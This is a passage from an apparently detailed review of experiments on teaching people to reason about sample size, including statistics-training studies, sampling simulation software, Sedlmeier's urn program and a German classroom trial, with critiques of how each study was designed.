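
| Training | Answers with a statistical idea | Share of these that used it well | Good statistical answers, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule and urn | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule, urn and examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

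The full training doubled the share of good answers, but that share was still less than half. The one-sentence definition made no significant difference, so a hint alone does not explain the gains. The rule with the urn worked about as well as the examples, and the two together worked better than either alone, at least in getting people to think of a statistical idea.

The improvement was about equally large for all three kinds of problem, including those about personal impressions, even though all the worked examples had concerned measurable things. Fong and colleagues tested this further with 166 students at the University of Michigan. Three groups learned the rule, saw the urn and read examples, but each group's examples came from a different kind of problem. Untrained students used statistical ideas in 53% of their answers, compared with 72%, 81% and 79% for the trained groups. No group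 did especially well on the kind of problem it had practised. The trained groups scored between 50% and 57% for good answers, compared with 25% for the untrained students.

A lesson about small samples could also make people reject adequate evidence. Fong and colleagues looked for this mistake in seven problems where the sample was large. In four of them, it was rare or equally common with and without training. In the other three, about 16% of trained people wrongly complained that the sample was too small, compared with about 10% of untrained people. One of these three problems described a tax auditor who had checked 4,000 randomly chosen returns. People who had learned only the rule were more likely to object to this sample than people who had also read the examples, including one in which a sample of 110 was large enough. People can't tell from the rule alone when a sample is large enough,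 so it offers little protection against the opposite error, non-belief in the law of large numbers.

These results show fairly broad transfer, since slot machines and choices of college have little in common with gumballs. But Fong and colleagues deliberately left out problems that almost nobody solves without training, citing Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper, the source of the hospital problem, as an example. Most of the problems they used require only the belief that a larger sample is a better guide than a smaller one, which Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer think people hold anyway. The lesson may therefore have taught people when to apply what they already knew, without helping them with questions about many samples.

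### A telephone survey about sport

People took the test right after the lesson, while the rule was fresh in their minds. To test students without linking the test to a lesson, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 male students taking an introductory statistics course at Michigan. The interviewer said she was conducting a survey of opinions on sport and did not mention the course. She called each student in either the first or the last week of the term, chosen at random.

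She asked, for example, why baseball's Rookie of the Year, the best newcomer of the season, usually does worse the next year. Many students said that success had made him lazy, or something similar. A statistical answer is that he probably won the prize in an unusually good year. The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16% at the start of the term to 37% at the end.

Another question was why the leading batting average is about .450 after two weeks of the season, although nobody has ever kept up such an average for a whole season. (A batting average is the share of a player's attempts that are hits.) The share of statistical answers rose from 50% to 70%. The statistical explanation is sample size. For a player whose true average is .280, the standard error is about .063 after 50 attempts and .020 after 500. An average of .450 is therefore 2.7 standard errors above his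 true average after 50 attempts, which one of several hundred players may well manage by luck, but 8.5 standard errors above it after 500.

The course did not improve answers to two other questions. One asked whether the better of two squash players should prefer a tie-breaker of one point or five. The better player should prefer five, because luck has less influence on a longer contest. The other asked students to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. Fong and colleagues had no explanation for these failures.

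The survey is good evidence that students can use statistics outside the classroom. Different students answered at each time, so practice with the questions cannot explain the rise. But the survey had no comparison group of students who were not taking statistics, so other courses may have contributed. It also did not measure retention, because the later calls came while the course was ending. A whole term of statistics is much more teaching than a lesson with an urn.

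Longer training is associated with larger differences in reasoning. Fong and colleagues asked people why a traveller who returns to a restaurant after a superb first meal is usually disappointed. Among students who had never taken statistics, 5% gave a statistical answer, such as that the first meal was lucky, compared with 80% of a group made up mostly of scientists with doctorates. The two groups probably differed in many ways besides their training. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, found that graduate training in psychology and medicine had large effects on how people reason.

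### Two weeks later, in a different subject

In *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*, Fong and Nisbett (1991) taught people the law of large numbers through worked examples about either sports or ability testing. To measure both retention and transfer, they then tested people on the same subject or the other one, either immediately or two weeks later.

In the immediate test, trained people did about as well in the subject they had not practised as in the one they had. Two weeks later, their performance in the practised subject had not declined. Their performance in the other subject had declined significantly but was still better than that of untrained people.

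Fong and Nisbett concluded that people had learned an abstract rule, rather than remembering the examples and solving new problems by analogy, for instance by treating a new employee's first week like a football player's tryout. Their memory tests suggested that the lasting improvement depended on remembering the rule, not the details of the examples.

This does not completely rule out that people use examples. People who understand a principle may still solve a problem by analogy with one they have seen before, and go wrong if the story is similar but the problem needs a different principle. Reliance on examples would also help explain the decline in the unpractised subject. Someone trained on sports will be reminded of the lesson by any later question about sports, but may not think of it in a question about an ability test. A purely abstract rule should be equally easy to recall in both.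 Perhaps people learned a rule but needed a familiar subject to remind them of it.

Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, accepted that the training produced a statistically significant improvement, but objected that most college students still did not apply the training to the example problems. By contrast, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* cites the 1986 experiments as proof that people can learn such principles in under an hour. Both descriptions are fair. In the New Jersey experiment, for example, the full training doubled the share of good answers, but that share remained below half.

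### Games and videos

More recent training has used computers, and one experiment followed people for longer. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested videos and games made to reduce errors that affect intelligence analysts. The videos took about 30 minutes and the games about 60. One video and one game covered representativeness, anchoring (relying too much on the first number that comes to mind) and social projection (assuming that other people think as you do). Another video and game covered three errors that have less to do with samples, such as looking mainly for evidence that supports what you already believe.

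The videos explained the errors, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid them. The games also made players commit the errors. Players had to make decisions on limited evidence. After each of three levels, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on more problems. The games explicitly taught some statistical rules, including that large samples represent a population more accurately than small ones.

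Morewedge and colleagues measured each error before the training, immediately after it, and again 8 or 12 weeks later. These are the smallest reductions they found for any of the errors:

| Training | Immediately afterwards | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 32% | 24% |
| Videos | 19% | 19% |

The improvement also extended to types of problem the training had not covered, and the delay was much longer than Fong and Nisbett's two weeks. But the main comparison was between games and videos, so it is unclear how much people would have improved just by taking the test several times. The figures also describe representativeness as a whole, and sample size is only one part of it.

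Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, added an untrained group. They randomly assigned people to play the game, watch someone else's game live on their own screen, watch the video, or, in the untrained group, take a five-minute break. One task in the game was to judge which of two species of fish was more common in a lake, using a small catch and a large one. Among the 277 people analyzed, all three kinds of training reduced bias more than practice with the test alone.

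Bishop and colleagues' measure of representativeness covered five errors, including the gambler's fallacy and sample size neglect. They reported that scores for sample size neglect improved whether people received instruction, played the game or watched it. The second test came immediately after the training, so the experiment could not show whether the improvement lasted.

The questions were also rather broad. In one that Bishop and colleagues quote, a ten-year-old girl scores two goals in her first soccer game, and her father predicts that she will be her team's top scorer over a season of 25 games. People rate their confidence in his prediction from 1 to 7. A low rating is sensible, but someone could give one just because proud fathers exaggerate, or because the training has made them doubt predictions in general. People don't have to say how much more confident they should be after four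 games, or sixteen. They could therefore give the ideal rating without knowing how quickly the standard error shrinks as the number of games grows.

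## Computer programs that draw samples in statistics courses

Advice to trust larger samples doesn't specify how much more to trust them. A computer program can show this by drawing hundreds of samples of one size and plotting their means, then doing the same with a larger size. Students who use such programs get much better at recognising what the plots should look like. But many still fail questions like the hospital problem, unless they have used the program to train on that kind of question. Most of the evidence comes from tests before and after a lesson, and none of the classroom studies randomly assigned students to use a program or not.

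### What the learner sees

Suppose a large population of exam scores has two equal peaks, one at 45 and one at 75, with few scores in between. The mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 16. A student using a typical program goes through these steps:

1. She selects the population, and the program displays its shape.
2. She sets the sample size to 4 and draws one sample. The program calculates the mean of the four scores and marks it on a second graph.
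3. She repeats this 500 times, and the marks pile up into an approximate sampling distribution.
4. She changes the sample size to 16 and then to 64, drawing 500 samples of each.

The pile gets narrower each time:

| Sample size | Standard error | Where about 95% of the means fall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 44 to 76 |
| 16 | 4 | 52 to 68 |
| 64 | 2 | 56 to 64 |

The distribution of means also has a different shape from the distribution of scores. Hardly anyone scores 60, but even with samples of four, means near 60 are the most common because they occur whenever two scores come from each peak. This happens in 6 of the 16 equally likely cases. All four scores come from the upper peak in only 1 of the 16, so means near 75 are rare.

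Students can easily confuse the size of each sample with the number of samples. Drawing 5,000 samples of four instead of 500 makes the graph of the sampling distribution smoother but no narrower. Students may also misread this graph as one of individual scores, because it looks the same even though each mark represents a whole sample. Many people already confuse sampling distributions with frequency distributions in this way.

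### The Galton board

A Galton board is a physical device that draws samples. In the usual design, a ball falls through rows of pins, bounces left or right with equal probability at each row, and lands in a slot at the bottom. With ten rows, the slot shows how many of the ten bounces went to the right, so each ball corresponds to a sample of ten coin tosses. A few hundred balls form a sampling distribution.

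The effect of sample size is harder to see on such a board. A board with 40 rows corresponds to samples of 40 tosses, but its pile is twice as wide as the pile on a 10-row board, with a standard deviation of 3.2 slots instead of 1.6. The spread is smaller only relative to the number of rows, since the standard deviation is 8% of that number instead of 16%.

The board that Piaget and Inhelder showed to children had only two slots. On such a board, each ball is one draw, and all the balls together make one sample. Jones and Harris also used a simple Galton board for their problem about falling balls, which nearly everyone solved. But Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer report that only 22% took sample size into account in another of Jones and Harris's problems, which used counters.

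Handling the board roughly doubled the share of correct answers on two questions, one about a single sample of each size and one about many samples. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, since the questions were about things other than the board. But a share that doubles must have started at 50% or less, so many people may still have answered wrongly. The finding is also not evidence about retention.

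Many teachers now combine physical and computer sampling. SERC's *How to Teach using Data Simulations* (2007), a guide for teachers, passes on the advice to begin with physical materials even when the class will later use a computer. It also warns that even well-designed simulations are unlikely to work unless the teacher carefully structures how students use them.

### A demonstration with 400 heights

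The post office questions come from research that also included a computer demonstration. In *Understanding the Effects of Sample Size on the Variability of the Mean*, Well, Pollatsek and Boyce (1990) trained people in random sampling and the sampling distribution of the mean, and tested their understanding along the way. Brown (2019) gives some of the details in *Growing Certain*, a dissertation on teaching the effect of sample size. The 21 participants, who had all failed a post office problem, saw a program build up a distribution of sample means from a population of 400 men's heights, with samples of 10 and of 100.

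Participants understood the effect of sample size better after the training, but they still could not correctly infer how much the mean varies. Because they had all failed the earlier problem, a few would probably have improved on a second attempt without any training.

Several participants worked out a correct explanation for themselves, which is that one extreme value has less influence in a larger sample. A man 30 cm taller than average raises the mean of 10 men by 3 cm, but the mean of 100 men by only 0.3 cm.

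Other explanations depended on the small population. Some participants said there were too few very tall men to fill a sample. Three said the sample of 100 was more representative because it included a larger share of the population. If a program picks 100 different men out of 400, the standard error is about 13% smaller than σ/√n. But increasing the sample from 10 to 100 reduces σ/√n by 68%, whatever the size of the population. The demonstration may therefore have encouraged the mistake Bar-Hillel described, of judging a sample by the fraction of the population it covers.

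### Recording the results

The most thorough classroom work on sampling programs began in the 1990s. Garfield and delMas (1990) had already designed a test for students who used Coin Toss, a program that simulated tosses of a fair coin to teach ideas such as the effect of sample size. Robert delMas then wrote a more ambitious program, Sampling Distributions, which he, Joan Garfield and Beth Chance tried in introductory statistics courses at two American universities.

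Most earlier reports on such software described the programs or the students' enthusiasm but did not test what the students learned. Hodgson (1996) was an exception, and found modest improvements among ten students on a summer course. The simulation also seemed to give them new misconceptions, such as the belief that a researcher needs many samples to draw a conclusion. A researcher usually has only one sample, and the simulation shows how much that sample could have differed by chance.

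delMas, Garfield and Chance (1999), in *A Model of Classroom Research in Action*, describe how they developed the program and the lesson that went with it. Students could choose a ready-made population or push the graph into any shape they liked. They could add samples one at a time or in larger batches, and lay a normal curve or the shape of the population over the pile of means. An early version displayed so many statistics that it overwhelmed some students.

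Before the session with the program, students were supposed to read a textbook chapter, and they drew samples by hand in class. Some classes, for instance, averaged the dates on pennies. The session took 60 to 90 minutes. Students drew 500 samples at each of several sizes, from 5 to 100, first from a normal population, then from a skewed one and finally from one with an unusual shape. They wrote down the statistics and answered questions about how the spread changed.

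The test used graphs instead of calculations. Each of its five problems showed a population and five possible distributions of 500 sample means. Students chose one graph for a small sample size and one for a larger size. In one problem, the population had an irregular shape and the sample sizes were 4 and 25. Both correct graphs were bell-shaped. The standard deviation of the sample means should be half the population's for samples of 4 and one-fifth for samples of 25.

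The researchers also counted some wrong answers as showing good reasoning. In the same problem, a student might choose a narrower copy of the population's distribution for the means of samples of 4, and an even narrower bell curve for the means of samples of 25. This student knows that the means of larger samples vary less, but not that the means of samples of 4 are already roughly bell-shaped in their distribution.

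After the lesson, 89 students chose the correct pair of graphs in 16% of problems, up from 8%, while random guessing would give about 4%. The share of answers that were either correct or good rose from 22% to 49%. The researchers were "surprised and disappointed" that so many students still misunderstood the results after watching thousands of samples.

### Predicting, testing and comparing

The researchers concluded that the students had never had to face their own mistakes. A student could copy down a smaller standard error for each larger sample without noticing that it contradicted her expectation. They turned to a theory from science teaching, which holds that people give up a mistaken idea only after they see evidence against it, and that even then they may explain the evidence away.

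In the new lesson, the test taken beforehand became part of the activity:

1. Students chose their graphs for all five problems, which amounted to making predictions.
2. They recreated each population in the program and drew 500 samples of each size.
3. They circled the graph that looked most like the program's result, and compared it with their prediction.
4. They answered questions about how the shape and spread differed from those of the population, and between the two sample sizes.

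The test afterwards used similar problems with different populations. In this table, acceptable answers include both correct and good ones:

| Lesson | Students | Acceptable before | Acceptable after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the results | 89 | 22% | 49% | 16% |
| Predict, test and compare | 141 | 16% | 72% | 36% |

*Assessing the Effects of a Computer Microworld on Statistical Reasoning* (delMas, Garfield and Chance, 1998) compared an old lesson with a new one in which students made predictions. The two groups did not differ significantly on any problem beforehand. Afterwards, the students who had made predictions did significantly better on four of the five problems. The share of acceptable answers rose by 56 percentage points with the new lesson and 27 with the old one.

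But the comparison was between successive classes, not groups chosen at random. Most of the students in the new lesson came from an open-admissions college at the University of Minnesota, which had supplied none of the 89 students in the earlier trial. The college also admitted students whose preparation was too weak for the rest of the university, but its statistics class met for five hours a week and had a computer for every student. These differences could have raised or lowered the new lesson's results.

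Students in the new lesson also worked through five problems like those in the final test, while the earlier students had mainly recorded figures. Some of the extra improvement may have come from this extra practice rather than from the surprise of a failed prediction. To separate the two effects, a third group would have to work through the same graphs without making predictions first.

### What students still got wrong

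Even after the new lesson, students chose the correct pair of graphs in little more than a third of problems. Many knew that the means of larger samples vary less but could not tell how much less.

The same researchers later tested 114 students, of whom 105 had used an updated program called Sampling SIM in a recent class. When asked whether larger samples give more accurate estimates, 88% answered correctly. Two other questions required the standard error, and only 4% got both right. The students understood that accuracy improves with sample size, as most people do without any training, but they had not learned by how much.

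Students also still had several misconceptions after the lessons. One was that the distribution of sample means looks more like the population as the samples get larger. This is true of the individual values within a sample, so students were applying a correct idea about frequency distributions to the wrong graph.

Another misconception was that the means of larger samples vary more. Of the 114 students, 19% chose graphs that implied this in at least one problem. An earlier experiment by Well and colleagues suggests a reason. Thirteen of their participants expected more variation in larger samples, and nearly all of the 13 chose the explanation that a larger group has more opportunities to include extremely tall or short men. A larger group does have more such opportunities, but each of those men has less effect on its average.

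Other students gave the right answer without knowing why it was right. Brown quotes one who said that the graphs should tend towards a bell shape, but explained, "That's just what I remember learning." Such a student can do well on familiar graphs and still not know how to approach a question that looks different.

In later versions of the lesson, students made a scrapbook with stickers to keep a visual record of how the distributions changed. *Using assessment to study the development of students' reasoning about sampling distributions* (delMas, Garfield and Chance, 2004) reports that the students were engaged and seemed to understand the material, but could not apply it to new problems. They had difficulty even with graphs that resembled those in the lesson.

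Brown describes an unpublished follow-up from 2006 that used word problems. On a problem about the accuracy of repeated weighings, 87% of students answered correctly, but people without training also tend to do well on it. The students were then asked about a year of records at the two post offices. Among those who had consistently chosen correct or reasonable graphs, 29% answered correctly, slightly less than the 33% expected from guessing. Some of the others may have realised that an average height of six feet would be almost unheard of at either office. Still, students who could recognise a narrower distribution of means showed no sign of using this knowledge on the post office problem.

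### Explaining why the means draw together

Brown thinks that these programs produce little transfer because they show students that sample means draw together as samples get larger, but not why. He designed activities around two explanations. The first, which he calls "swamping", is that one extreme value matters less in a larger sample. The second, "heaping", is that as samples get larger, a greater share of the possible samples have a mean close to the population mean.

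Counting the possible sequences explains heaping. If a machine produces a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, two of the four possible sequences of two results are all zeros or all ones. With four results, this is true of 2 sequences in 16, and with ten results, of 2 in 1,024. As samples grow, sequences with a more even mixture increasingly outnumber the extreme ones, though extreme samples can still occur.

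Five students worked through the activities in more than six hours of individual interviews, and Brown analysed one of them in detail. This student already tended to think in terms of swamping and learned to express the idea better, but had great difficulty thinking about many sample means at once, which heaping requires. The case suggests that swamping is the easier explanation to teach, perhaps because students can see it in a single growing sample, but it cannot show whether the activities work in general.

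### Sedlmeier's urn

Sedlmeier based his programs on a theory of where intuitions about chance come from. In *Intuitive Judgments about Sample Size* (2005), he argues that people learn by association from experience that larger samples give more exact estimates. They see events one at a time and can keep a rough count of them. They don't experience a probability of 0.01 or the percentages of boys born on 365 separate days in this way, so they have no ready intuition for questions that use such quantities.

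If this is right, an animation of sampling should help people, but should not be enough for questions about many samples. Sedlmeier, in *Technology for Developing Statistical Thinking* (2014), reports that animations improved answers to questions about both one sample and many, but a large gap between the two kinds of question remained. In *The distribution matters* (1998), he had tried to reduce the gap by giving people many hints, without success. He recommends adding an explanation when a lesson deals with many samples.

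In Sedlmeier's training program, users fill a "virtual urn" with balls, choose their colours and symbols, and watch the program draw from it with or without replacement (Sedlmeier, 2002, *Improving Statistical Reasoning by Using the Right Representational Format*). For the hospital problem, half the balls can stand for boys and half for girls. A draw of 15 balls with replacement then represents one day in the smaller hospital, and its percentage of boys becomes one entry in the sampling distribution. Users also solve problems themselves and get feedback from the program.

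Sedlmeier tested a version of this training in 1999 on 20 German students. Some questions were like the hospital problem, others asked about results near the middle of the distribution, such as between 40% and 60%, and a third kind required participants to construct a sampling distribution. Brown reports that average scores were between 20% and 50% before the training and about 80% one week and five weeks after it.

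This is the best evidence that people can learn to answer questions about many samples and still do so weeks later. The study had no comparison group, but practice with the test is unlikely to explain such a large rise, given how badly people usually do on these questions. It is less clear what made the training work, because besides watching the urn, students practised on very similar problems and read a rule that proportions from larger samples are more likely to be close to the true one. Someone could use that rule to pick the correct hospital without imagining any samples. The rule would help less in constructing a distribution, so the good results on that task suggest that students had learned more than the rule.

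The delayed tests also used the same kinds of problem as the training, so they measured retention but not the sort of transfer that the American students had failed to show. Sedlmeier's students might have done better than the American students on the post office question, which closely resembles the hospital problem, but no better on an unfamiliar task such as judging how many people a study needs.

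### Counts and probabilities after three months

Sedlmeier did use comparison groups in experiments on a different kind of problem, in which people revise a probability after getting new evidence. In his example, 1% of women who have a mammogram have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it. People have to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

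People find this much easier when they imagine 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, 99 test positive too. So 8 of the 107 women with a positive result have cancer, or 7.5%. The same calculation with probabilities is

(0.01 × 0.8)/(0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1)

Fewer than 10% of participants in several studies solved the problem when it was stated in probabilities, and doctors did no better than other people.

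Sedlmeier compared two programs that used almost identical tree diagrams. One tree showed counts of women and the other showed probabilities. Both worked well at first, but only the training with counts lasted:

| Training | Correct soon after training | Correct after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with counts | about 95% | about 95% |
| Tree with probabilities | about 85% | about 45% |

Training in the formula did equally poorly in the long term, with almost none of its effect left after a week. The two trees would have looked almost equally good on a test given straight after these lessons, which is a strong reason to include a delayed test in any trial of a sampling program.

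Sedlmeier (2000), in *How To Improve Statistical Thinking*, presents such results as an alternative to teaching rules, which he considers only moderately successful. But they do not apply directly to sample size. The hospital problem is already stated in numbers of babies and days, and most people still get it wrong. Sedlmeier accepts that counts are not enough here, because the hard part is imagining how the percentages vary from day to day.

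### Courses built on simulation

A single session with a program may be too short to change how students think. Some American colleges have therefore made simulation the basis of the whole introductory course. Students learn significance testing, for example, by having a computer shuffle the data between two groups many times and counting how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the one observed.

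In 2012, Tintle and colleagues compared how much students retained from a simulation course and from a conventional one, testing both groups again some months after the teaching had ended. The simulation students had retained more of the ideas their course emphasised, and at least as much of the rest.

A delay of months makes this a stricter test than most. But the students were not randomly assigned to their courses, and the two courses differed in much more than the use of simulation. The test also covered introductory statistics in general, so a better score does not mean students had become less likely to trust small samples.

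Sedlmeier (2014) found the same weakness across the field. Developers had put a great deal of work into software for teaching statistics but had never systematically tested most of it. Those who did test their software usually compared the same students before and after using it, with no control group. Results were mixed, and teaching with the new technology was not generally better than traditional teaching.

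## A 25-minute lesson in sixth grade, tested again three weeks later

Unlike the university studies of sampling programs, a German experiment used random assignment, though of whole school classes rather than individual pupils. *Sensitivity to Sample Size* (Sommerhoff, Weixler and Hamedinger, 2022) compared three short lessons on sample size with a lesson on another subject. Pupils improved most when they discussed extreme cases, such as rolling ten sixes in a row. Those who rolled dice and plotted how the results stabilized improved only slightly, about as much as those who compared birth statistics.

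### The classes and the test

The 256 pupils were in ten sixth-grade classes at Gymnasien, the more academic type of German secondary school. Their teachers had introduced the law of large numbers about six months earlier. Existing teaching programs on the subject took longer than the roughly two hours that the Bavarian curriculum, for example, allows for it in sixth grade. Sommerhoff and colleagues therefore fitted everything into one 45-minute period, with 25 minutes for the lesson and five minutes for a test before and after it. Hamedinger taught the lesson to all ten classes.

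Each test had five multiple-choice questions:

- Three asked whether an unusual result is more likely in a small sample or a large one, much like the hospital problem.
- One asked which of two samples is more likely to come close to the expected proportion.
- One asked what happens to a proportion as the number of trials grows.

Before the lessons, pupils scored 32% on average, about what they would get by guessing among three answers. But they were not simply guessing, since they chose "equally likely" 51% of the time on the questions about unusual results. They did best on the question about a growing number of trials, which fits Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's view that people already believe a larger sample gives a more accurate estimate.

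### The three lessons and the control lesson

Three classes compared monthly birth statistics. In a small city in their region, the share of boys varied between 20% and 67% from month to month. In a larger city it varied between 46% and 57%, and in Germany as a whole between 51% and 52%. Pupils plotted the figures for the small city and for Germany on one graph and discussed why the small city's line varied so much more.

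The comparison with the whole country could mislead pupils into concluding that Germany's figure is steady because it includes everybody, not because it includes tens of thousands of births. Bar-Hillel described this mistake, and according to the review *How do students reason about statistical sampling with computer simulations?* (2024), even students who are fairly strong in statistics make it. One student argued that a population of a million probably contains more than 30 extreme values, so a sample of 30 could consist entirely of them. That is possible, but the chance is tiny if extreme values are rare, and it hardly depends on the population's size.

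Another three classes simulated births with dice, counting an odd number as a boy and an even number as a girl. Pupils threw five dice 20 times, then calculated and plotted the total share of boys after each throw. The standard error of this share falls from 22 percentage points after five simulated births to 5 points after 100. Each class then compared its graphs.

That comparison matters because a single graph flattens partly through overlap between its points. The share of boys after 100 rolls includes the first 95 rolls, so it can't be very different from the share after 95. If 50% of the first 95 births were boys, even five more boys would raise the share only to 52.5%. To see how much separate samples of 100 differ, a pupil has to look at other pupils' graphs. *Effects of simulation in understanding the law of large numbers*, a study of 12 Colombian pupils aged 12 to 15 who used a computer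 simulator, suggests that pupils also need to connect the results they see with the set of possible outcomes.

The last three classes on sample size collected no data. Hamedinger described events with dice and coins, and pupils voted electronically on how likely each one was. The events included getting three sixes in ten rolls, which has a probability of about 16%, and getting ten sixes in ten rolls, which has a probability of about 1 in 60 million. After the class discussed the votes, pupils decided, first alone and then in pairs, which events were the most and least likely.

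The control class played a game in which two players bet on the sum of two dice. One player won on sums of 2 to 6 and the other on sums of 7 to 11, and pupils worked out why this was unfair and how to make it fair. The lesson involved chance and many dice rolls but did not cover sample size.

### Why extreme cases should help

If boys and girls are equally likely, the probability that all of n babies are boys is

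0.5ⁿ

Each additional birth halves the probability of a day with only boys, which is 1 in 32,768 at the hospital with 15 births and about 1 in 35 trillion at the one with 45. A pupil can see that such a day is more likely at the smaller hospital without calculating either number. To calculate the probability of more than 60% boys, a pupil would have to add up the probabilities of many different cases.

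An extreme case also makes the wrong answer less tempting. "More than 60%" sounds the same for both hospitals, but "all 15" and "all 45" draw attention to the number of babies.

The idea for this lesson came from an experiment that two of the three researchers had published with a colleague in 2019. In that experiment, 242 students training to be mathematics teachers answered several versions of the hospital problem in different orders. They got 32% right on the first version they saw and 54% right overall. They did better when the two hospitals differed more in size and when the percentage of boys was further from 50%. When all the babies were boys, saying so in words also helped. After answering such a version, students did better on less extreme ones too. They answered all the versions in one sitting, so it was unclear whether the benefit would last.

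However, extreme cases show only that an extreme result is less likely in a large sample, not that a result close to the expected one is more likely. A pupil might even conclude that every result becomes less likely as the sample grows. The probability of exactly half heads does fall, from 25% in 10 tosses to 8% in 100, but the probability of between 40% and 60% heads rises from 66% to 96%.

### Results straight after the lesson

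The average score of all 256 pupils rose from 32% to 42%. The table gives the improvement for each lesson as Cohen's d, with percentage-point estimates based on the reported effect sizes and the overall rise.

| Lesson | Rise in score | d, all questions | d, unusual results | d, closeness to the expected proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme cases | about 22 points | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.08 |
| Birth statistics | about 7 points | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
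| Rolling dice | about 6 points | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The control class did slightly worse the second time, but the change was not statistically significant. No lesson significantly improved answers to the question about a growing number of trials, not even the dice lesson, which was about exactly that.

In the extreme-cases group, only 19% of answers to the questions about unusual results were still "equally likely", compared with more than 42% in each of the two groups that worked with data. Sommerhoff and colleagues think most pupils already knew the law but did not notice that it contradicted their first answer, and that extreme cases helped them notice. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the same scores it is meant to explain and had no separate measure of what pupils noticed.

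Another possible explanation is that each lesson taught pupils to favour one size of sample without teaching them when to choose it. The extreme-cases lesson improved answers only to questions like the hospital problem, where the right answer is the smaller sample. Only the two lessons with data improved answers to the question about closeness, where the right answer is the larger sample. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since only one question was about closeness and the differences between the lessons on it were not statistically significant.

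The choice of questions certainly influenced the overall result, because three of the five were the kind that the extreme-cases lesson helped with. The lessons might have ranked differently on a test with three questions about closeness and one about unusual results.

The dice lesson was also a poor test of computer simulation. Rolling and recording 100 births took up much of the 25 minutes, and each pupil produced only one graph. A program could have drawn hundreds of graphs in that time and compared samples of different sizes. The results are a reason to prefer extreme cases to a short session with real dice, but not necessarily to computer simulation.

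### Results three weeks later

Three weeks after the lesson, Sommerhoff and colleagues invited the pupils to take a third test online, with a chance to win €20. Only 76 took it, and 12 of them had made mistakes in their personal codes, so the researchers could match 64 pupils' results with the earlier tests.

The pupils who took part scored 47% on average, with no significant change since the end of the lesson. The extreme-cases group scored 58% and the control group 28%. Together, the two groups that had worked with data scored about 37%. Compared with the first test, scores improved by 1.06 standard deviations for extreme cases, 0.63 for dice and 0.38 for birth statistics, but only the improvement for extreme cases was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that extreme cases were the only approach with a longer-lasting effect.

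That conclusion is too strong. The reported statistics imply that the 64 pupils were divided very unevenly:

| Lesson | Pupils in the first two tests | Pupils in the third test |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme cases | 76 | 31 (41%) |
| Birth statistics | 78 | 18 (23%) |
| Rolling dice | 75 | 12 (16%) |
| Control | 27 | 3 (11%) |

With only 12 pupils, an improvement of 0.6 standard deviations would miss significance more than half the time. The dice lesson's nonsignificant result is therefore not evidence that its effect had disappeared. The gap between the dice and extreme-cases groups was only about one standard error, and improvement did not differ significantly when all four groups were compared directly (p = 0.14).

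Pupils from the extreme-cases lesson were more than twice as likely to return as those who had rolled dice, which is likely to bias the results. Perhaps one teacher reminded a class about the test, or pupils who felt they had understood the lesson were keener to be tested again. Comparing pupils' scores with their own earlier ones removes some of this bias but not all, because those who returned may also be those who remembered more. Pupils also took the third test online without a researcher watching, so some could have had help.

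The third test repeated one of the earlier sets of questions with slightly different numbers. It measured retention, but not transfer to new kinds of problem.

### What ten classes can and cannot show

With five questions, one more correct answer raises a pupil's score by about 20 points. Luck has a large influence on such a score, but much of it averages out over 75 pupils. If pupils' results were independent, the difference in improvement between two lessons would have a standard error of about 4 points. The experiment would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 11 points but would usually have missed one of 5 points, so it can't show that dice and birth statistics work equally well.

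In fact, pupils' results are not independent. Classmates have the same mathematics teacher, and if the lesson falls on a hot Friday afternoon, it does so for all of them. With ρ as the share of the variation in improvement that lies between classes, and m as the number of pupils in a class, the variance of a group's average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For a class of 25 and a share of 10%, the factor is 3.4, so the class provides about as much information as seven independent pupils.

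This can greatly increase the number of pupils a trial needs. Stallasch, Lüdtke and colleagues calculated in *Multilevel Design Parameters to Plan Cluster-Randomized Intervention Studies on Student Achievement* that a trial assigning whole groups needs 4,080 pupils from 68 schools to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 on fourth-graders' mathematics. Assigning pupils individually reduces that to 504. The German experiment needed fewer than 4,080 because it was designed to detect a larger effect and could subtract each pupil's first score, but its analysis treated the 256 pupils as independent.

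The main result probably remains significant after correcting for differences between classes. On the questions about unusual results, the extreme-cases group improved more than either of the groups that worked with data, by about six standard errors. If 10% of the variation in scores is between classes, this advantage falls to just over three standard errors, still above the usual significance threshold of 2.8 for comparing three classes with three others. On the test as a whole, the advantage falls from four standard errors to about 2.2, which is below the threshold. These figures are only a guide, because the true share of variation between classes is unknown.

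The evidence for the other two lessons is weaker. By a rough calculation, each group's gain exceeded the control class's by less than two standard errors, even assuming that pupils' scores were independent. The control class had only 27 pupils, and one class cannot show how much untrained classes differ. Some of the small gains may have come from taking a similar test twice in 45 minutes.

### A longer course in the Netherlands

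Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with more classes, but a later Dutch trial gave pupils far more practice with sampling. In *Effects of a Learning Trajectory for statistical inference*, Van Dijke-Droogers, Drijvers and Bakker (2024) tested a course of twelve 45-minute lessons on 267 ninth-graders aged 14 or 15.

The pupils first drew repeated samples from a closed box of marbles, looked at how the results varied and tried to work out what was inside. Then they built a model of a real situation in TinkerPlots, a statistics program for schools, and had it draw many samples to judge which results were likely. They followed these steps with categorical data in the first six lessons and with measurements in the other six.

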